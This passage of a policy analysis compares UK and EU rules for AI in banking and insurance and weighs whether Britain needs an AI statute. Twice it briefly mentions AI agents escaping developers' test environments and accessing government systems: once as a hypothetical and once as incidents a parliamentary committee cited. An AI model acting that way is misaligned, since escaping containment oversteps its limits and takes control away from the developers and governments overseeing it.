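The Dublin applicant already has stronger rights to an explanation under other EU law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask how an automated credit assessment used their data to reach its result. A revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also provides for an explanation and a human review when a lender's assessment involves automated processing. The details depend on how Ireland puts the directive into national law. Article 86 of the AI Act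 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it may add little for this applicant.

The rules in London and Dublin differ more if a loan officer looks at the score before refusing the loan. In London, the safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply if the officer's involvement is meaningful. In Dublin, the bank will still have to disclose that it uses a high-risk system, because the AI Act also covers systems that only help people decide.

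The Act adds more through the records it makes the bank create than through larger fines, since both countries already allow heavy ones. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the bank's AI Act documents through the Central Bank when they need them for their work. This could help them find a pattern of discrimination that no single applicant could see. British banks also keep records of their models, but no rule requires them to assess a model's effect on fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator.

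If the Dublin bank launches its model a month before the deadline and does not change the design afterwards, the last column of the table will not apply.

### Motor insurance, which neither side lists

In March 2022 the charity Citizens Advice reported that people of colour were paying about £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. This figure came from people who had asked the charity for help with debt, who may not be typical of drivers. The charity therefore also collected test quotes, and found no significant difference between customers of different ethnic backgrounds at the same postcode. But quotes were at least £280 a year higher in areas where people of colour made up more than half of residents. The charity said that crime, road accidents and deprivation could not explain the gap.

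The Association of British Insurers replied that its members never use ethnicity to set prices. The test quotes are consistent with this, but the reply does not rule out indirect discrimination, which can occur without any data on ethnicity. Insurers could still have a good defence if claims cost more in those areas. They have detailed claims records that the charity lacked.

Under guidance the FCA published in July 2022, a firm may break the Consumer Duty if its algorithms produce consistently worse outcomes for some groups of customers, unless it can objectively justify the difference. In 2025 the FCA studied the costs of motor claims and concluded that they explained most of the recent rise in premiums. That finding does not explain why drivers in one area pay more than those in another.

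The AI Act would give a driver in Dublin little extra help. The driver's insurer does not have to assess how its motor pricing model affects fundamental rights, and the driver cannot use Article 86 to demand an explanation of a pricing decision. The EU relies instead on insurance, equality and data protection law, much as Britain does.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision in the EU, published an opinion on how supervisors should apply insurance law to AI systems that are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. It covers fairness, data, record-keeping, explainability and human oversight. EIOPA (2025) says the opinion sets no new requirements. For motor insurance, the EU's approach is therefore close to the FCA's, since both rely on general rules and a supervisor's explanation of how they apply to AI.

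The opinion may still influence British insurers. The pricing blog Burning Cost (2026) argues that many UK pricing teams belong to European groups, such as AXA and Allianz, which are likely to use one set of AI standards throughout. It also calls the opinion's template for documenting a pricing model the closest thing to a worked example that any regulator has published.

An insurer could test for an ethnicity gap by comparing prices and claims costs across ethnic groups. The Digital Omnibus allows insurers to use sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions, even for systems that are not high-risk. UK data protection law also allows firms to use data on ethnicity to monitor equal treatment. Neither the AI Act nor the FCA's rules specifically require a motor insurer to run the test.

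### When the EU Act applies to British firms

The AI Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley. A London company that sells credit-scoring software to an Irish bank will therefore be a provider under the Act. The Act also covers firms outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU, so a British lender that scores applicants in London for loans in Dublin will have to comply. A British bank that lends only in the UK is outside the Act, even when its customer is an Irish citizen.

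## Does Britain need an AI statute to fill gaps the FCA cannot?

People who call for "an AI Bill" in Britain may mean any of three laws, which would affect a bank or insurer in very different ways.

| Proposed law | Who would have new duties | What would change for a bank or insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on regulators | The FCA and other regulators, which would have to consider the five principles | Nothing directly, though the FCA might have to explain why it had not acted on a principle |
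| Economy-wide law on risky uses | Companies and public bodies that build, sell or use AI for purposes the law treats as risky | New duties for models such as credit scores, perhaps with a second regulator enforcing them |
| Law on frontier developers | The few companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models | No new duties unless it trains such a model, but possibly better safety information from suppliers |

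An argument for one of these laws may not support another. If an AI agent breaks out of a developer's test environment, that is a reason to control developers, but not a reason to give lenders more rules on credit scoring. The duty on regulators would matter least in finance, where the FCA already has wide powers.

Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) lists the dangers of AI in finance that the Treasury Committee identified in January. They include opaque credit and insurance decisions, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, misleading advice from unregulated services such as ChatGPT, dependence on a few American technology firms, and trading systems that all move the same way in a crisis.

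The regulators can already act on some of these problems. The FCA writes the rules on what lenders tell their customers, so it could require lenders to say when a model has influenced a decision. The Bank of England can study herding and test for it. Exclusion is harder to deal with, but a law like the EU's would not solve it, because the EU law does not oblige anyone to lend or insure. The limits of the FCA's legal powers matter more for AI tools from companies it does not regulate, and for the suppliers that regulated firms depend on.

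### Financial help from outside the perimeter

The 2000 Act makes it a crime to carry on a regulated activity as a business in the UK without permission or an exemption. The Treasury lists most of these activities in an order, which largely determines the regulatory perimeter. The list includes advising someone to buy a particular investment, but not explaining how pensions work or recommending an ordinary savings account.

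A general-purpose chatbot can cross this line in the middle of a conversation. A user might ask how index funds work, describe her savings, and then ask which fund to buy. If the chatbot names one, its answer looks a lot like regulated advice. But it is less clear whether a company that sells a tool for answering every kind of question is in the business of advising on investments.

If it is not, the FCA cannot apply the Consumer Duty to the answer. The user normally cannot complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, or claim from the industry's compensation scheme if the company fails. General consumer law still gives her some protection, because it bans misleading commercial practices and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies for them.

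AI agents that act for consumers raise the same problem. A company whose agent starts payments from a customer's bank account may already need authorisation under payment services law. If the agent instead compares loans and fills in the forms, whether the company needs authorisation may depend on exactly what the agent does and how the company earns its money.

The FCA's Board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The results appeared on 6 July in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). The review drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, and reported that one in five UK adults were already open to letting AI make decisions for them. It found that AI could help people who now go without advice or never switch provider, but could also increase fraud and other harm. Mills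 made seven priority recommendations to the Board:

- secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter;
- strengthen coordination and oversight across the system;
- monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory framework;
- expand the FCA's AI Lab;
- lay the foundations for finance in which AI agents carry out transactions;
- use AI agents in the FCA's own supervision;
- develop a trusted, public-interest AI service that helps people manage their money.

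None of the seven recommendations calls for an AI statute. They rest on the view that the present framework is sound enough to keep but likely to come under strain as customers hand more decisions to software. Because they are only recommendations, publishing them did not change the FCA's regulatory perimeter.

The FCA cannot change its perimeter, the list of activities it regulates, on its own. It can publish guidance on where the perimeter lies and act against companies that cross it, but adding an activity takes a Treasury order, which Parliament normally has to approve. The Treasury used this route for buy now, pay later credit. A review for the FCA recommended regulating these loans in February 2021, and FCA regulation began in July 2026. Closing the perimeter gap may therefore need new law, but not necessarily an AI statute, and even the simpler route of a Treasury order can take more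 than five years.

Widening the FCA's perimeter could also do harm. If every chatbot that discusses investments needed FCA permission, some developers would probably block the subject, and people who cannot afford an adviser would lose a source of help. The Treasury would have to decide which services to cover, such as those that recommend a specific product or act on a customer's behalf, and an AI statute would require the same decision.

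### Suppliers that many firms share

The FCA can hold a bank responsible for a model it bought, but has much less power over the company that made the model. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 partly addresses this problem by letting the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system.

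The Treasury has now designated nine companies as critical third parties. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, are the Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle companies that provide cloud services, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). BlackRock, for example, supplies financial institutions with its Aladdin investment software. The government expects the total to stay small, although the law sets no limit.

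A designated supplier must give regulators regular assurance about its services, test how well they would withstand disruption, and report major incidents such as cyberattacks and power cuts, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA and Bank of England agree new rules for third parties*. The FCA, the PRA and the Bank oversee these suppliers jointly, and can make and enforce rules for them. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

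The Treasury Committee asked for both AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026. So far the Treasury has designated the big cloud companies, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. The Committee welcomed the July designations and said the government might need to add specific AI firms as the sector's use of AI grew, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell access to AI models through their clouds, but the oversight covers only services that are systemically important to finance, so it may not extend to those models.

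A survey by the Bank and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of financial firms' high-materiality systems, broadly the ones whose failure would matter most (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure does not show how many of the systems depend on the same few suppliers. If many firms share a supplier, a single failure there could affect them all.

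Even if the Treasury designated a large AI developer, the regime would deal with only part of the risk. It is well suited to an outage that stops payments at several banks at once, but less suited to a model that keeps running and gives slightly unfair or inaccurate answers at all of them, because nothing has been disrupted. The FCA would have to raise the problem with each bank under its ordinary rules, and the banks might not be able to fix the model.

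### The case for an economy-wide law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the broadest recent case for a statute in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee of MPs and peers, which held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions, concluded that the law on AI was "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates them, so people can suffer harm without redress. The committee also objected that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often know less about the risks.

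Its proposed bill would ban some uses of AI, require prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights, and place duties on companies throughout the supply chain. Organisations would have to disclose when and how they use systems that can significantly affect people. A single statutory body would take complaints, monitor harm, set codes of practice and punish breaches.

For a bank, prior approval could be a bigger change than anything in the EU's rules on credit scoring. Under the EU Act, the provider checks its own credit-scoring system before launch. If Parliament put credit scoring in the committee's high-risk group, a British lender might have to wait for official permission to use a model. Today the FCA authorises the lender but does not normally approve each model.

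The committee also wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a human in the process should not count as meaningful involvement. This could help a customer whose loan officer accepts a model's score without question. But data protection law already requires human involvement to be meaningful, so clearer guidance and better enforcement might achieve much of this.

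The complaint about liability applies less to customers in finance than to customers in most other sectors. A saver misled by a chatbot that a bank bought from a developer can seek compensation from the bank, without working out which of the two caused the mistake. Whether the bank can recover its loss from the developer depends largely on their contract. A statute that moved some liability to developers would therefore help banks more than it would help their customers, although customers might benefit if it made developers more careful.

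The four main examples in the committee's summary also come from outside finance: sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline, and facial recognition in public places. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told the inquiry that the gaps are in areas with no dedicated regulator, such as recruitment and benefits. These examples are good evidence that some people lack protection, but they do little to show that bank customers need the same new law.

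### The case for a law on frontier developers

Two months later, on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a narrower case in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They were mainly concerned with the most capable models, which they said were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. They cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped test environments and accessed government systems.

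The committee identified ten gaps. Several concern powers to inspect a model, obtain safety evidence before its release, or stop it. Others concern independent checks on developers' safety claims, compulsory incident reports, and controls on models that developers use internally. The committee also wanted a definition of acceptable risk, stronger safeguards for releases that a developer cannot undo, clearer liability, and protection for whistleblowers.

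The FCA could not fill most of these gaps with better guidance, because it does not regulate AI developers. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has the expertise but no statutory power, so developers work with it voluntarily. A law on developers could also help banks meet their existing duties. The FCA has found that firms struggle to judge their suppliers' use of AI. Banks could do this more easily if developers had to report incidents and let independent experts verify their safety claims.

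The benefit would depend on the system. A bank that builds a customer assistant or a payment agent on a frontier model would probably learn something useful, but one that buys a credit score from a specialist vendor might learn nothing, because the small statistical model behind it would not be a frontier model. The law would therefore do little for a customer who thinks such a score is unfair.

### The case against an AI statute

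Rules that do not mention a technology tend to last longer. The FCA published the final Consumer Duty rules in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they still apply when a firm's chatbot misleads customers. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, had no specific duties for general-purpose models, so EU lawmakers had to add them during negotiations.

Sector regulators also understand details that a central AI regulator would have to learn. Insurers can reasonably use age to price life insurance, because older people are more likely to die during the policy, but an employer who used age to select job applicants would usually be breaking the law. A general rule on biased AI would have to allow for such differences. Computer Weekly reports that regulators that gave evidence to the human rights committee preferred a coordinating body to a single AI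 regulator, and argued that sector regulators were better placed to oversee AI in their fields.

A second set of rules would also create extra work. A lender's model already falls under financial, data protection and equality law, and an AI statute could require another assessment of it for another authority. The EU reduced this problem by having financial supervisors enforce its high-risk rules on banks, and Britain could do the same. But if the FCA would be enforcing the rules, it could arguably write them itself without a new statute.

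The EU's delay to its high-risk duties also weakens the claim that a statute would quickly give firms certainty, though it does not show that the duties are wrong. A British bill would need time to pass through Parliament, and might then need technical standards and a new regulator.

Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies, by contrast, told the human rights committee's inquiry they would welcome more consistent standards across the world. Executives from Meta and Microsoft gave evidence on 25 February. Common standards would cut the cost of complying with different national laws. The companies also have an interest in arguing for them because a global agreement may take much longer than a national law.

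British rules might also make developers slower to release models in the UK. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. This is a problem for banks that need new models to find security flaws. But the UK had no AI statute when these delays occurred, and other laws may explain some of the four-point difference from the EU, so the figures don't show how a British law on developers would affect releases.

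Most of these arguments depend on an existing regulator that knows the market and has the power to act. They are convincing for a bank's credit model, less convincing for recruitment software, and weakest for frontier developers, which have no sector regulator whose work a new law would duplicate.

### The government's position in late 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. Narayan has since not ruled out legislation, but he has not promised an AI bill either. In a letter to the business committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour Party conference he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model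 in Britain. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports that a lawyer at CMS said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but that is not a ban on training.

On 12 October the minister promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but not to rely on law alone. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Britain created an inspectorate in 1833. This example supports leaving finance to the FCA, which already has supervisors. The comparison is more awkward for frontier AI, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills and the AI Security Institute has no equivalent right.

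A week later the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, who opposes the amendment, describes it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, which is to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Both accounts describe a security measure, which could matter to banks if it covered models their suppliers depend on but would not help a customer challenge a loan decision.

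According to Business Quarter, the government emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators in its 20 November reply to the human rights committee. Relying on those regulators works better for finance than for recruitment.

On 30 November, the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs and questions the prime minister, asked Burnham about an AI bill. He indicated that countries should agree on common principles first. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" at the group's November 2027 summit. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the compact's four aims: people should keep control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should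 serve the public good. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

According to Business Quarter, Burnham accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit, and that the cyber bill does not fully deal with AI's wider challenges. The government has set no timetable for an AI bill.

Putting international agreement first makes some sense for frontier models, because most of the leading developers are abroad and their products cross borders easily. It makes much less sense when a lender in Leeds uses a model to assess a local customer. The FCA could require that lender to disclose its use of the model, and the Treasury could propose a change to the regulatory perimeter or designate an AI developer, without waiting for the G20 to agree.
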